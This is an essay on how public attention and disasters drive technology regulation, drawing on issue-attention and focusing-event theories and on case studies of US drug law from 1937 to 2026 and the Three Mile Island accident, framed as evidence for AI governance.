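# Crisis-driven policymaking and the issue-attention cycle in technology regulation

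## How public attention to a problem rises and falls

Crisis-driven policymaking means making or changing rules mainly in response to a disaster or scandal. Democracies have regulated many dangerous technologies this way, imposing stricter rules on medicines, nuclear reactors, oil tankers, banks and aircraft after something went visibly wrong. In finance, the rules have also tended to weaken as memory of a crash fades, a pattern the legal scholar John Coffee calls the regulatory sine curve. How well this approach has worked elsewhere is important evidence of whether it could work for the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, where the first catastrophe might be irreversible.

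Specialists often know about a danger well before the disaster, so ignorance alone can't explain why the law comes afterwards. Public interest then fades, often while the danger is still there, so it isn't fading just because the problem has been solved. Political scientists have tried to explain both patterns since the 1970s, mostly with American evidence, and four of their accounts have become standard.

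### Downs's five stages

Anthony Downs named the issue-attention cycle in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the best-known account of how public attention fades. He wanted to explain why American concern about the environment had suddenly risen much faster than the environment itself had changed. He argued that what the public sees as a crisis depends less on real conditions than on a regular cycle of heightened interest followed by boredom. The cycle has five stages, which vary in length from issue to issue but, he thought, almost always come in the same order.

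In the pre-problem stage, a bad condition exists and some experts or interest groups are already alarmed, but most people pay it little attention. Downs added that conditions are usually far worse then than by the time the public takes notice. His examples were racism, poverty and malnutrition in the United States.

Downs called the next stage "alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm." A dramatic series of events, such as the urban riots of 1965 to 1967, suddenly makes the public aware of the problem and afraid of it. The public is also optimistic about solving it. Downs wrote that Americans press their political leaders to claim that every problem has a solution, and that they tend to assume the solution will not change the structure of society.

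In the third stage, more people gradually realise that real progress would require money and, above all, sacrifices by large groups of people. This is because the problem often results from arrangements that benefit someone, sometimes millions of people. Car use, for example, causes traffic jams and a good deal of smog, but it also gives millions of drivers mobility. Downs allowed that a technical fix can sometimes remove the harm without requiring any sacrifice besides money. He thought the public initially expects such a fix for nearly every problem and is usually wrong.

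Intense public interest then declines, almost imperceptibly at first. Some people get discouraged, others feel threatened by the subject and push it out of their minds, and others get bored. Downs thought most people feel some mixture of these. By this time another issue is usually entering its own stage of alarmed discovery, and it attracts more attention because it is newer.

The fifth stage, the post-problem stage, is a long period of lesser attention with occasional revivals. Downs noted that government may have created new institutions, programmes and policies while interest was high, and that these "almost always persist" and often have some effect after the public has moved on. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which the federal government set up early in the War on Poverty of the 1960s. By 1972 poverty had faded as a central public issue, but the office still existed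 and many of its programmes had done well, though with far less money than they would have needed to reduce poverty decisively. An issue that has been through the cycle can also regain public interest or become linked to whichever problem dominates later, so on average it receives more attention and effort than one the public has never discovered.

Downs did not think every problem goes through the cycle. Those that do generally have, to some degree, three traits:

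- Most people do not suffer from the problem nearly as much as some minority does. The minority can number in the millions and still be, in his estimate, usually less than 15 per cent of the population.
- The arrangements that cause the suffering bring significant benefits to a majority or to a powerful minority.
- The problem has no intrinsically exciting qualities, or has lost them. When television stopped showing riots every night, interest in the underlying problems dropped sharply.

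Downs had social problems such as poverty and poor public transport in mind, but his description also fits hazardous technologies fairly well. An unsafe drug or a badly run oil tanker harms few people compared with the number who want medicine and fuel. The companies that would pay for stricter rules are also better organised than the future victims, who do not yet know who they are. A disaster makes the problem exciting for a while. Downs's reasoning therefore suggests that public concern will rise sharply after an accident and then fade.

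Downs based the issue-attention cycle on his own perception of the environmental issue and did not measure anything. Later critics have said that he drew too many stages and overlooked how links between issues can raise or suppress attention and how new institutions can sustain it. Attention to the environment also did not quite follow the cycle. Resources' *Environment an Enduring Concern*, which reviewed a decade of opinion polls, found that pollution had largely disappeared from people's answers when pollsters asked them to name the biggest problems, but that support for environmental protection had held up. Measuring support may well be more useful for predicting whether a safety rule will survive, since a rule can last a long time on quiet approval.

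### The event that starts the rise

Downs said little about what starts the cycle. He mentioned dramatic events and then added "or for other reasons". In *After Disaster*, the political scientist Thomas Birkland compared the political outcomes of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and asked why some of them change the agenda and eventually the law while others do not.

The term "focusing event" was not his. John Kingdon had coined it in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) for a crisis, a powerful symbol or even a policymaker's personal experience that calls attention to a problem. That is too loose to study systematically, and DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *During Disaster*, an article that Birkland co-wrote, set out the narrower definition he had introduced in 1997. A potential focusing event has to meet these conditions:

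- it is sudden;
- it is relatively rare;
- it does harm, or reveals the possibility of greater harm in future;
- the harm falls, or could fall, mainly on a definable place or community of interest;
- policymakers and the public learn of it at virtually the same time.

The last condition means that officials and industry have no time to settle on a response before everyone else hears the news. The third covers even events that did little damage, if they showed what could happen.

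The word "potential" is used because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention an event will attract. DeLeo and colleagues list conditions that make a large effect more likely: suddenness, severity, how people frame the cause, and the agencies and laws already in place. They also point out that when officials can present an event as unforeseeable, blame shifts from human failure to chance. This is hard to reconcile with Downs's first stage, in which experts were already worried. An inquiry that establishes who knew what before the accident therefore matters politically as well as technically.

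Public attention to a problem does not always change policy. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, found that most of the natural disasters and industrial accidents he examined changed the dominant issues on the agenda in their field, and that interest groups often fight to expand or contain the issue. According to DeLeo and colleagues, school shootings in the United States attract a great deal of political attention but seldom lead to a change of policy, because the subject is so contentious that each side fills the debate with its own version of the problem. Even when a new law passes, it is weak evidence that anyone has learned from the event, since many laws that follow a disaster only give more money to existing programmes without any check on whether those programmes worked.

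The definition also leaves out some very large disasters. Scores of academic publications had described the COVID-19 pandemic as a focusing event. DeLeo and colleagues tested that description by comparing the pandemic with earlier outbreaks, including SARS, Ebola and swine flu, using mentions in the *New York Times* and the *Congressional Record* from 1995 to 2020. COVID-19 strongly affected both, but it did not meet Birkland's criteria for a focusing event. Experts had expected a pandemic, the harm had no geographical boundary, and the problem became known over weeks and months as cases accumulated. At the time of the study, the pandemic had also not yet produced robust lessons for similar hazards.

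They concede that the boundary is blurred. The 2009 swine flu and the 2014 Ebola epidemic made thousands of people ill so fast that the rising numbers had much the same effect as a sudden shock. But a danger that builds gradually may never produce a single moment that gets everyone's attention.

### Timing, and the long periods without change

Some events that get everyone's attention lead to a law, while others lead to little change. Kingdon's explanation starts with three streams that run largely independently of each other. It replaces the textbook picture, in which officials notice a problem, compare the options and then pick the best. In the problem stream, conditions compete for policymakers' notice through statistics, feedback on existing programmes and focusing events. The policy stream consists of proposed solutions, which specialists develop whether or not anybody is currently asking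 for them. The politics stream consists of the party make-up of government, the preferences of interest groups and the national mood, meaning what elected officials think the public wants.

A policy window is the period when people recognise a problem, a workable solution is available, and politicians have both the motive and the opportunity to adopt it. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in a recent book on Kingdon's framework, describe it as an often fleeting opportunity to join these three streams. People who invest time in joining them are known as policy entrepreneurs. They do much of their work early, because by the time policymakers turn to a problem it is usually too late to design a solution from scratch. The Global Family Research Project's *Evaluation Based on Theories of the Policy Process* describes how advocates may write a proposal, wait for a suitable problem and then attach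 the proposal to it. The proposal has a better chance if it is technically feasible, reasonable in cost, compatible with decision-makers' values and attractive to the public.

Most policy windows close without producing any policy change. A summary of Kingdon in the Commons Library's *Assessing and Opening Policy Windows* gives the usual reasons: the problem seems to have gone away, people conclude that the effort is leading nowhere, the crisis passes, a key person leaves, or no single alternative emerges. A problem can seem to have gone away even when no one has fixed it. Of these reasons, preparation can address the last, since legislators who agree that something must be done may still disagree about what to do.

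On this view, policymakers respond to a disaster mainly by adopting a proposal that already exists. A good one may happen to be available, but if the only finished draft addresses the previous decade's problem or suits a particular interest group, it may pass anyway.

In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argued that policy stays nearly still for long periods and then changes in large jumps. They called this punctuated equilibrium, a name they took from the palaeontologists Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould, who had described the evolution of species in similar terms. Policy stays still because institutions have settled habits, organised interests defend arrangements that suit them, and decision-makers can attend to only a few matters at once. Pressure for change can therefore build for years with almost no visible effect until there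 is a trigger, such as a change in party control of government, a shift in public opinion, a court ruling or a disaster.

Pressure does not always produce a sudden change in policy. Campaigners mobilised heavily against the tobacco industry in the American states between 1990 and 2003, but Michael Givel found no sudden, large change in state policy over that period. The habits and interests that block a rule before a disaster can also protect it later, once agencies and companies have organised themselves around it.

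All four accounts describe a sudden burst of activity, but they explain different things. Downs explains why attention fades, and Birkland explains what triggers the burst. Kingdon explains the timing, in particular why one burst of attention produces a law and the next does not. Baumgartner and Jones explain the long periods of stability between bursts. The four accounts are mostly compatible.

Downs and Birkland disagree mainly about how much lasts after public attention fades. Downs expected the public to lose interest with the problem still largely unsolved, and he gave little emphasis to the institutions that survive. Birkland puts much more weight on what an event can leave behind, and DeLeo and colleagues give two examples. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill broke a long legislative deadlock and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, and the attacks of September 11 changed aviation security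 around the world. Finding out how often events have such lasting effects requires statistical tests across many disasters, not just two famous successes.

### Peters and Hogwood's test

*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) was the first serious attempt to check the cycle against records. Peters and Hogwood had noticed that Downs never made clear whether the public realises the costs before or after government has acted. If the public realises them before, its interest may fade and leave nothing behind. If it realises them only after a law has passed, its interest has already led to agencies and programmes, which do not disappear when people get bored.

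So they measured what government did, using the *United States Government Manual* to code every change they could find in the structure of the federal government between March 1933 and July 1982. They coded 2,071 events, each as an initiation (a new organisation), a succession (one organisation replacing another that had dealt with a similar problem or clientele) or a termination (an abolition with no replacement). They then sorted the events into fifteen policy areas and a residual category, and counted them by decade.

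One advantage of using organisations as a measure is that setting one up usually takes a law or something similar, and so an explicit decision, whereas a budget can grow merely because more people qualify for a benefit. But governments sometimes rearrange offices without changing their work, or change a policy without reorganising. The Army Corps of Engineers, for instance, greatly changed its approach to the environment while its structure stayed much the same. Peters and Hogwood acknowledged this weakness, and also that some of the coding was a matter of judgement.

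They did find a cycle. Almost every policy area had at least one clear peak decade. Public works, agriculture and commerce peaked in the 1930s, defence in the 1940s, welfare and transport in the 1960s, and energy, health and the environment in the 1970s. Some peaks were much steeper than others. The environment had 67 per cent of its activity in its peak decade, while natural resources had only 29 per cent.

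Organisational activity was also somewhat related to public concern. Peters and Hogwood compared it with the results of 79 Gallup polls from 1935 to 1981 that asked Americans to name the country's most important problem. Twelve of their policy areas appeared in the answers. Organisational activity peaked in the same decade as public concern in seven of these areas and in the following decade in four. Social welfare was the only area where it peaked before public concern. The creation of new organisations, taken alone, matched public concern less closely, peaking before it in three areas.

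Peters and Hogwood also found support for Downs's remark about the post-problem stage. In five areas, activity was on average 66 per cent higher after the peak decade than before it, but the evidence is weaker than that figure suggests. They counted education among the five and treated it as having peaked by the 1960s, although their own table shows its total activity peaking in the 1970s. They left out housing, which did peak in the 1940s and whose activity in the following decades was no higher on average than in the 1930s. The direction of the finding is plausible, and clear in welfare and defence, but the exact percentage is not very reliable.

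Peters and Hogwood's main correction to a simple reading of Downs is that government does not go quiet after public excitement peaks, but continues to work, mostly by replacing and repairing the bodies it has created. Such replacements, or successions, made up 38 per cent of organisational changes in commerce during the 1930s, when the New Deal was rapidly creating agencies, and 76 per cent in the 1940s. In agriculture the share reached 82 per cent in the 1940s. Peters and Hogwood attribute this partly to the mistakes governments inevitably make when they do a great deal in a short time, which later force them to design something better. Other replacements came about because the original problem had gone away, a programme could develop only through a new body, or political priorities had changed.

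Some of the policy changes made in the quiet period after a crisis will be retreats, but others will be corrections that the hurried first version needed, and the two can look identical on an organisation chart. The politics are also different in this second round, because nobody has to argue any longer that the problem is government's business. There is now an agency with something to lose, including its staff and budget, and often an organised group of clients who have a right to be consulted and a stake of their own.

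Peters and Hogwood thought that wars and energy crises should not follow Downs's path, since the Second World War could hardly fade away because people had grown tired of it. An industrial accident falls in between. The event is external and undeniable, but it ends quickly, and then most people can no longer see the danger. Peters and Hogwood's data cannot show in detail what happens next. A count by decade misses a six-month surge of interest, and it records an agency as existing whether it is enforcing its rules vigorously or has lost half its inspectors.

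Closing that gap requires studying individual cases and asking three questions about each. The first is whether, before the event, specialists had documented the danger, anyone had drafted a bill, and who was in a position to push it. The second is what changed afterwards and how quickly, counting new duties and powers separately from extra money for old programmes. The third is what remained ten or twenty years later in budgets and enforcement, as well as in the text of the law.

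## Poisoned medicines and United States drug law, 1937 to 1962

American drug law is old enough to show how rules made after a disaster last over decades. In 1937 a medicine poisoned about a hundred Americans, and in 1962 the public learned that a sedative had caused thousands of birth defects, nearly all abroad. Each time, Congress passed a bill that had been stalled for years, and the main duties in both laws still apply to drug companies.

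### A poison that was legal to sell

Under the Food and Drugs Act of 1906, companies did not have to test a new drug for safety before selling it. Even the rules against false claims were hard to enforce. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proved in court that Banbar, a diabetes remedy whose maker offered it as an alternative to insulin, did not work. The agency still lost, because it could not show that the manufacturer intended to defraud anyone.

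Reformers saw an opportunity when Franklin Roosevelt became president in 1933. According to *Part II*, FDA's history of the resulting law, they wanted quality standards for food, a ban on false therapeutic claims, control of advertising, a clear right to inspect factories, and coverage of cosmetics and medical devices. A five-year struggle between interest groups followed, which is the subject of the book *Food and drug legislation in the New Deal*. Most of the arguments had been settled by 1937, but Congress had still not acted (Ballentine, 1981, *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*).

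Sulfanilamide treated streptococcal infections effectively, and patients had taken it safely as a tablet and a powder. In June 1937 a salesman for the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported that customers in the southern states wanted a liquid. The company's chief chemist found that the drug would dissolve in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical normally used as an antifreeze. The company checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not for toxicity, and sent out 633 shipments of "Elixir Sulfanilamide". Ballentine writes that a few simple animal tests would have revealed the danger. Medical journals had already reported that diethylene glycol could damage the kidneys.

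The first shipments of the elixir left in early September. Reports of deaths in Tulsa reached the American Medical Association on 11 October, and the FDA heard three days later from a New York doctor. The agency assigned almost all of its 239 field inspectors and chemists to the search. They went through thousands of order slips and questioned 200 salesmen, and one inspector found a bottle on a patient's grave. They and local officials recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons. The unrecovered elixir killed 71 adults and 34 children, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*, which estimates that the search saved as many as 4,000 lives.

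The FDA could seize the product only because of its name. "Elixir" implied a solution in alcohol, and this one contained none, so the agency could charge misbranding. If Massengill had called it a "solution", selling it would have been legal.

Walter Campbell, the FDA commissioner, called the charge "technical and trivial" and used the case to argue for the stalled bill. He also reminded the public of dinitrophenol, another new drug, which had been killing and blinding people for some years. Officials already knew that untested drugs were dangerous, but the earlier deaths had not persuaded Congress to act. The elixir fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event much better. It killed people within weeks, a single product was responsible, and newspapers and radio stations warned the public while the FDA was still looking for the bottles.

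Roosevelt signed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in June 1938, about eight months after the first reports. Its most important provision for medicines required a company to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. Ballentine says Congress added this new-drug section to prevent another such tragedy. The FDA's history does not list testing before sale among the reformers' main demands, so the disaster seems to have changed the content of the bill as well as getting it passed.

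The new system still had a weakness. American Nurse's *FDA marks 50 years of Kefauver-Harris amendment* explains that a company could start selling a drug 60 days after filing if the FDA did not object, and that the agency had at most 180 days to refuse.

### Thalidomide and a bill about prices

In 1959 Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee began hearings on the drug industry in his antitrust subcommittee. He mainly complained that patients were paying too much for drugs that did too little. The economist Sam Peltzman, who became the best-known critic of the resulting law, summarised the argument fairly in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). In his account, a company could make a minor variant of an existing drug, patent it and promote it to doctors with exaggerated claims. Doctors were not sceptical enough because they did not pay for the drugs. A former medical director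 of a drug company told the senators that companies "market so many of their failures".

Kefauver's bill was meant to lower prices and increase government control over the industry. It did not get enough support in the Senate, according to *Orphans in the Market*, a history of policy on drugs for rare diseases.

While the bill was stuck, Frances Kelsey, a newly hired medical officer at the FDA, was reviewing an application to sell the sedative thalidomide under the name Kevadon. Clarke's *50 Years Ago* notes that Canada and 20 European and African countries had already approved the drug, but Kelsey did not. The 1938 Act let the FDA refuse any application that failed to show the drug was safe, so she did not have to prove that it was harmful.

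Thalidomide caused severe birth defects when women took it during pregnancy. Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* reports more than ten thousand cases worldwide. The story broke in the United States in July 1962, and news of Kelsey's role aroused public support for stronger rules. The company applying to sell the drug had sent it to about 1,200 doctors to try on patients. Some 20,000 Americans had taken it, and 17 babies with defects linked to the drug were born in the United States.

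Kefauver reintroduced his bill with new safety provisions that the FDA had drafted, but without most of the clauses on price competition. Both houses passed it unanimously, and President Kennedy signed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments on 10 October 1962, less than three months after the policy window opened.

The thalidomide scandal was about safety, but the main new requirement in the 1962 amendments was that companies prove a drug works. That requirement would not have stopped thalidomide, which did work as a sedative, and the 1938 safety rule had already kept it off the American market. Thalidomide exposed a gap in the rules for experimental drugs, which companies could hand out freely to qualified investigators as long as the drugs were labeled as experimental. The amendments addressed this gap by requiring companies to submit their plans for clinical tests and allowing the FDA to stop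 a test at any point. They also removed the deadline for the agency's decision, so a drug could no longer go on sale just because the FDA had not objected in time.

The effectiveness requirement came out of Kefauver's hearings. He had argued for three years that drug companies made claims they could not support, and thalidomide gave the public a much more frightening reason to distrust them. Legislators who wanted to respond that summer had his bill in front of them. This fits Kingdon's account of lawmaking almost exactly, because the solution existed first and its supporters attached it to a problem it had not been written for. The price provisions, the bill's original purpose, mostly did not survive, probably because nobody could present them as protection against dangerous drugs. Peltzman doubted that Congress would have required proof of effectiveness without thalidomide.

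Herder (2023) warns in *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency* that too much attention to one harmful drug can hide the institutional history behind a reform. The warning applies to the 1962 law, because someone who knew only about the birth defects could not have predicted its contents.

Thalidomide was largely a near miss for the United States, but it still changed the law. Later cases can show whether that happens often. This near miss was unusually persuasive because thousands of birth defects abroad left little doubt about what the drug did, the same pills were in American medicine cabinets, and Congress had a bill and an agency ready to enforce it. The case is therefore only limited evidence on whether harm short of catastrophe would be enough to change the law on AI.

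### Why the rules lasted

Ballentine credits the 1938 Act with saving the United States from a thalidomide disaster like Germany's. If that is right, a rule Congress wrote after one disaster prevented another 24 years later, long after most people had stopped thinking about the elixir.

This is largely because the duty applies before sale. If a law only bans dangerous products and leaves inspectors to find them, companies can break it unnoticed when the agency loses money or political support. If companies need approval first, an underfunded agency may become slow, but the product stays off the market in the meantime. This was fully true only after 1962, when Congress abolished the deadline.

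The FDA was also a permanent agency that existed before either disaster. Peltzman calculated that its budget, adjusted for inflation, grew by 6.6 per cent a year from 1947 to 1962, 18 per cent a year in the next two years, and 4.4 per cent a year from 1964 to 1970. Growth surged and then slowed, much as Downs would have expected, but the budget continued to rise. The 1962 law also gave the agency new work. It could now remove ineffective older drugs from the market, and the National Academy of Sciences began reviewing all drugs on sale from before 1962.

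Drug companies also adapted to the stricter rules. Grabowski and Vernon, in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, found that the rules were a major cause of higher drug development costs and risks, and that innovation had become more concentrated in large multinational firms. A firm that has already paid for the staff and trials needed to get approval has less reason to campaign against the requirement, which also hinders smaller competitors. Peltzman found that the amendments had not hurt drug producers, although he did not think they worked as a disguised cartel.

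*Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* describes the 1938 and 1962 laws as "crisis-driven regulatory panic" that committed drug development to inefficient animal testing. It points out that thalidomide does not cause birth defects in rats and mice, the most common laboratory animals. If that criticism is right, the habits that kept the safety rule from being repealed also preserved a poor way of testing for safety.

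### Peltzman's criticism

Peltzman's more famous objection was that the 1962 law kept useful drugs from patients. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities (drugs with a single formula that nobody had marketed before) a year from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

The number of new drugs might have fallen even without the 1962 amendments, so Peltzman built a model to estimate how many would have been introduced without them. He fitted it to data from 1948 to 1962, using the number of prescriptions sold, spending on doctors' services and the number of new drugs already introduced. The model predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, and Peltzman attributed the whole gap between the predicted and actual numbers to the amendments. A comparison with Britain also suggested that the amendments had reduced the number of new drugs. The United States introduced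 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960 and 1961, but about half as many from 1966 to 1971.

The harm from a smaller supply depended on how useful the missing drugs would have been, so Peltzman estimated the consumer surplus they would have generated, which is the value buyers get from a product beyond what they pay for it. He put the loss at $300 million to $400 million a year, and added about $50 million because established drugs faced less price competition. He weighed these losses against the money patients no longer wasted on ineffective drugs, which he estimated at $139 million a year on pessimistic assumptions, or $56 million if doctors gradually stopped prescribing drugs that did not work. He concluded that the law had the same effect on consumers as a 5 to 10 per cent tax on their drug purchases.

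The economist Milton Friedman publicised these findings in a *Newsweek* column in 1973, according to Reason's *Spotlight* (1976). A 1977 essay in the Cato Institute's archive says policymakers gave an "exceedingly chilly reception" to attempts to weigh the costs and benefits of the post-1962 rules. McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) commented on Peltzman's analysis in the journal that had published it, under the same title as his article, *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*.

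Peltzman's figures give some reasons for caution. The number of new drugs had already dropped from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the amendments passed. Peltzman modelled this as a market cycle that would have reversed, but he had only 15 annual observations. He also used the American Medical Association's evaluations to check whether the law had screened out poor drugs. Of the 80 evaluated drugs from 1960 to 1962, 16 (20 per cent) looked ineffective or worse value than an alternative, compared with 9 of the 94 (about 10 per cent) from 1964 to 1970. A difference this large would arise by chance roughly 7 per cent of the time, and Peltzman judged it too uncertain to count as a decline. Reason stated flatly that the law had not reduced the incidence of ineffective drugs, which is more than the data can support.

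The bigger problem is that the article does not cover the law's effects on safety. Peltzman acknowledged that his method was inadequate for unusually harmful or beneficial drugs. He referred readers to a longer study, in which he found that including these drugs made the net cost larger. His 5 to 10 per cent is therefore best read as an estimate for ordinary drugs.

*Peltzman Revisited*, a recent paper, supports part of his case. It finds that faster approval of vaccines in 2020 had enormous net benefits, and that lowering barriers to generic drugs helped consumers even though it discouraged some innovation. This is good evidence that delaying approval can do serious harm, but much weaker evidence against requiring proof of effectiveness, since the 2020 vaccines went through large trials.

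The 1962 law probably reduced the number of new drugs substantially, but its net cost is much less certain. Peltzman also identified a kind of harm that crisis-driven policymaking tends to miss. Parents and journalists know when thalidomide has injured a child, but a patient who dies because nobody developed a drug usually does not know that it could have existed, so these deaths do not produce a focusing event.

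### The effectiveness rule in 2025 and 2026

Companies still have to prove that a new drug works, but the FDA now often accepts less proof. The law requires "substantial evidence" from "adequate and well-controlled investigations", and for decades the agency interpreted the plural to mean at least two trials. A second trial cuts the chance that a useless drug will pass by luck from 250 in 10,000 to about 6 in 10,000, according to Mondaq's *FDA Announces A Single Pivotal Trial As The New Default Standard*.

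Congress relaxed the two-trial standard in 1997 by explicitly allowing the FDA to rely on one trial plus confirmatory evidence, such as data on how the drug works or results from a related disease. In 2024, 66 per cent of the new drugs that the FDA's drug centre approved relied on a single trial, according to BioSpace's *FDA’s One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution*. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, reviewed approvals from 2016 to 2024 and found that from 2017 they were most often based on one study. He thought this might speed up access but worried about the strength of the evidence. By 2025, then, two trials were the standard mainly for common diseases.

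In February 2026 the FDA commissioner, Marty Makary, and a senior colleague, Vinay Prasad, announced in a medical journal that one trial would become the default for all new drugs. Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre for more than 20 years, told the Associated Press that the change made sense, as reported in The Independent's *FDA will drop two-study requirement for new drug approvals* (2026). Makary and Prasad later left the agency. The FDA then published revised draft guidance that does not adopt their default, as Mondaq's *FDA Emphasizes Totality-of-the-evidence Approach In Revised “substantial Evidence” Draft Guidance* (2026) explains, but does treat a single trial as a routine route to approval.

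In its comments on the draft, the Center for Science in the Public Interest (2026), a consumer group, quoted two ways a company can take that route. The company can combine an ordinary well-controlled trial with strong confirmatory evidence, or a "highly persuasive" trial with early-phase confirmatory evidence.

The FDA has continued to become more flexible, especially for rare diseases. Akin's *FDA Focuses On Individualized Gene Therapy Development* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the agency proposed that companies could usually add new variants of an approved gene-editing treatment using laboratory data, without further clinical studies, if they stayed within agreed limits. Legal 500's *FDA Signals A “Fit-for-Purpose” Era For Rare Disease Developers* (2026) reports that in the same week the acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, said he wanted "fit-for-purpose" evidence requirements to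 become the norm for rare diseases. The FDA can become much more flexible by reinterpreting what counts as substantial evidence, but only Congress can repeal the requirement that companies provide it.

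## Three Mile Island and the regulation of nuclear power

A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down on 28 March 1979. Congress had needed to pass a new law after each of the drug disasters, but this time the United States already had a specialised regulator with most of the powers it needed. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had opened in 1975, after Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The accident did very little measurable harm to health, but it changed how the NRC supervised plants for decades afterwards.

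### How the reactor melted

Water carried heat away from the core at Three Mile Island in two separate loops. The first ran through the reactor under high pressure and passed its heat to the second, which made steam for the turbine. At about 4 a.m. the pumps feeding the second loop stopped. The turbine and the reactor then shut down automatically, as designed. But radioactive decay keeps producing heat after a reactor shuts down, so it still needs cooling.

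The NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* reports that pressure then rose in the first loop, and a relief valve opened to reduce it. The valve should have closed once the pressure fell, but it stuck open and cooling water poured out as steam. Control room instruments indicated that the valve had closed.

The operators also had no gauge for the water level above the core. They judged it from the level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the first loop, and that level was high even though the loop was losing water. Emergency pumps had started to replace the lost water, but the operators feared the pressurizer would fill completely, so they cut the flow to a trickle. They also turned off the main coolant pumps, which had begun to vibrate. The water level dropped, the core overheated, and about half of it melted.

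The containment building held. The roughly 2 million people in the area received an average extra radiation dose of about 1 millirem, compared with about 6 for a chest X-ray. The highest possible dose at the site boundary was less than 100 millirem, roughly what people there receive from natural sources in a year. According to the NRC's history, studies over two decades found no increase in cancer attributable to the accident. The agency has an interest in that conclusion, but researchers at Columbia University and the University of Pittsburgh also found negligible effects on health.

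During the Three Mile Island accident, nobody could be sure that the public would escape serious harm. Joseph Hendrie, chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), worried that a hydrogen bubble in the reactor vessel might explode. About 144,000 people left the area over five days. The NRC then determined that the vessel contained too little oxygen for the bubble to burn. The accident was therefore a near miss for the public, although it destroyed the reactor. It fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event because it revealed the possibility of much greater harm.

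### The earlier incident at Davis-Besse

The same kind of valve had stuck open 18 months earlier, on 24 September 1977, at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. That incident began in almost exactly the same way, with a loss of water to the steam generators, and the operators also cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power, and the crew discovered the open valve in time to prevent damage. Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor that day, later defended the Three Mile Island crew in *TMI operators did what they were trained to do* (Derivan, 2014).

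Babcock & Wilcox had designed the reactors at both Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island, and some of its engineers understood the danger. Joe Kelly wrote a memo on 1 November 1977 suggesting that the company warn its customers. *A Little Background*, Devanney's blog account of the dispute, says that Kelly worked in the engineering department, while a separate services department trained operators and wrote procedures. Someone in the services department replied that the Davis-Besse operators had done the right thing.

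Bert Dunn, who ran emergency cooling analysis, sent a stronger memo in February 1978. He proposed instructing operators to leave the high-pressure emergency pumps running until either another cooling system had worked steadily for ten minutes or the reactor's pressure and temperature were back to normal. He called the issue "a very serious matter". The company still had not sent the instruction to its customers when the operators at Three Mile Island throttled their pumps.

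The regulator did no better. The NRC acknowledges in its history that similar malfunctions had occurred at other plants and that nobody had absorbed the information or passed it on. Specialists had found the danger and written down a remedy that would have cost almost nothing, but nobody with the authority to issue it was required to respond to them.

### The response in 1979 and 1980

President Carter appointed a temporary commission under Dartmouth College president John Kemeny, rather than relying on a permanent board like the one that investigates plane crashes. The Kemeny Commission concluded in October 1979 that the main problems lay with people and organisations rather than with equipment. It found that none of the communities within five miles of the plant had an emergency plan. It also accused the NRC of putting licensing ahead of safety and of retaining "some of the old AEC promotional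 philosophy" among its senior staff.

The commission wanted a single administrator to replace the NRC's five commissioners. Carter kept the five but replaced Hendrie as chairman and gave the position more authority. The NRC also commissioned its own inquiry and, as The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* recounts, combined the lessons into an action plan with short-term and long-term goals.

The plan and the rules that followed changed several things in how plants operated:

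- Operators had to meet stricter standards for training, testing and licensing, and made more use of simulators.
- At least two NRC inspectors worked full-time at every plant.
- A new NRC office collected and reviewed reports of malfunctions, which was the most direct answer to Davis-Besse.
- Every utility had to prepare a plan for evacuating people within ten miles of its reactor and to test it regularly.

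Two of these ideas predated the accident. The NRC first authorised resident inspectors in 1977, and an NRC chronology shows that planners proposed the ten-mile zone in 1978. As with Kefauver's drug bill, the accident gave officials a reason to adopt or expand what specialists had already worked out. They did so in months rather than years, largely because the NRC could issue most of these requirements itself.

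The industry also created its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), in 1979. INPO sends teams of experienced staff to evaluate plants and shares lessons from incidents with the utilities. Utilities had a strong reason to cooperate, since an accident at the worst-run plant could turn the public against all of them. INPO does not replace the regulator. It keeps its plant evaluations confidential, so outsiders can't easily judge how strict it is.

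The emergency planning rule, probably unintentionally, let states obstruct nuclear plants by refusing to plan for an evacuation, since the NRC could not force state governments to take part. New York did this to the Shoreham plant on Long Island, arguing that the island could not be evacuated in time. Shoreham was finished but never went into commercial operation.

### Safer plants and fewer orders

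American reactors became much more reliable over the next three decades. The NRC's *Fact Sheet on Plant Safety Performance After the TMI-2 Accident* compares 1985 with 2007:

| Measure | 1985 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Events with serious safety implications, per plant | almost 2.5 | 0.1 |
| Unplanned automatic shutdowns, all plants | over 500 | about 50 |
| Workers' total radiation dose, compared with 1985 | 100% | less than 20% |

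These figures start six years after the accident, so they lack a baseline from before the reforms. They also combine the effects of the NRC's rules, INPO's work, ordinary experience and the utilities' commercial interest in avoiding shutdowns. The accident probably led to some of the improvement, because the reforms addressed the operating mistakes and unreported malfunctions that these measures partly reflect, but this series alone does not show how much.

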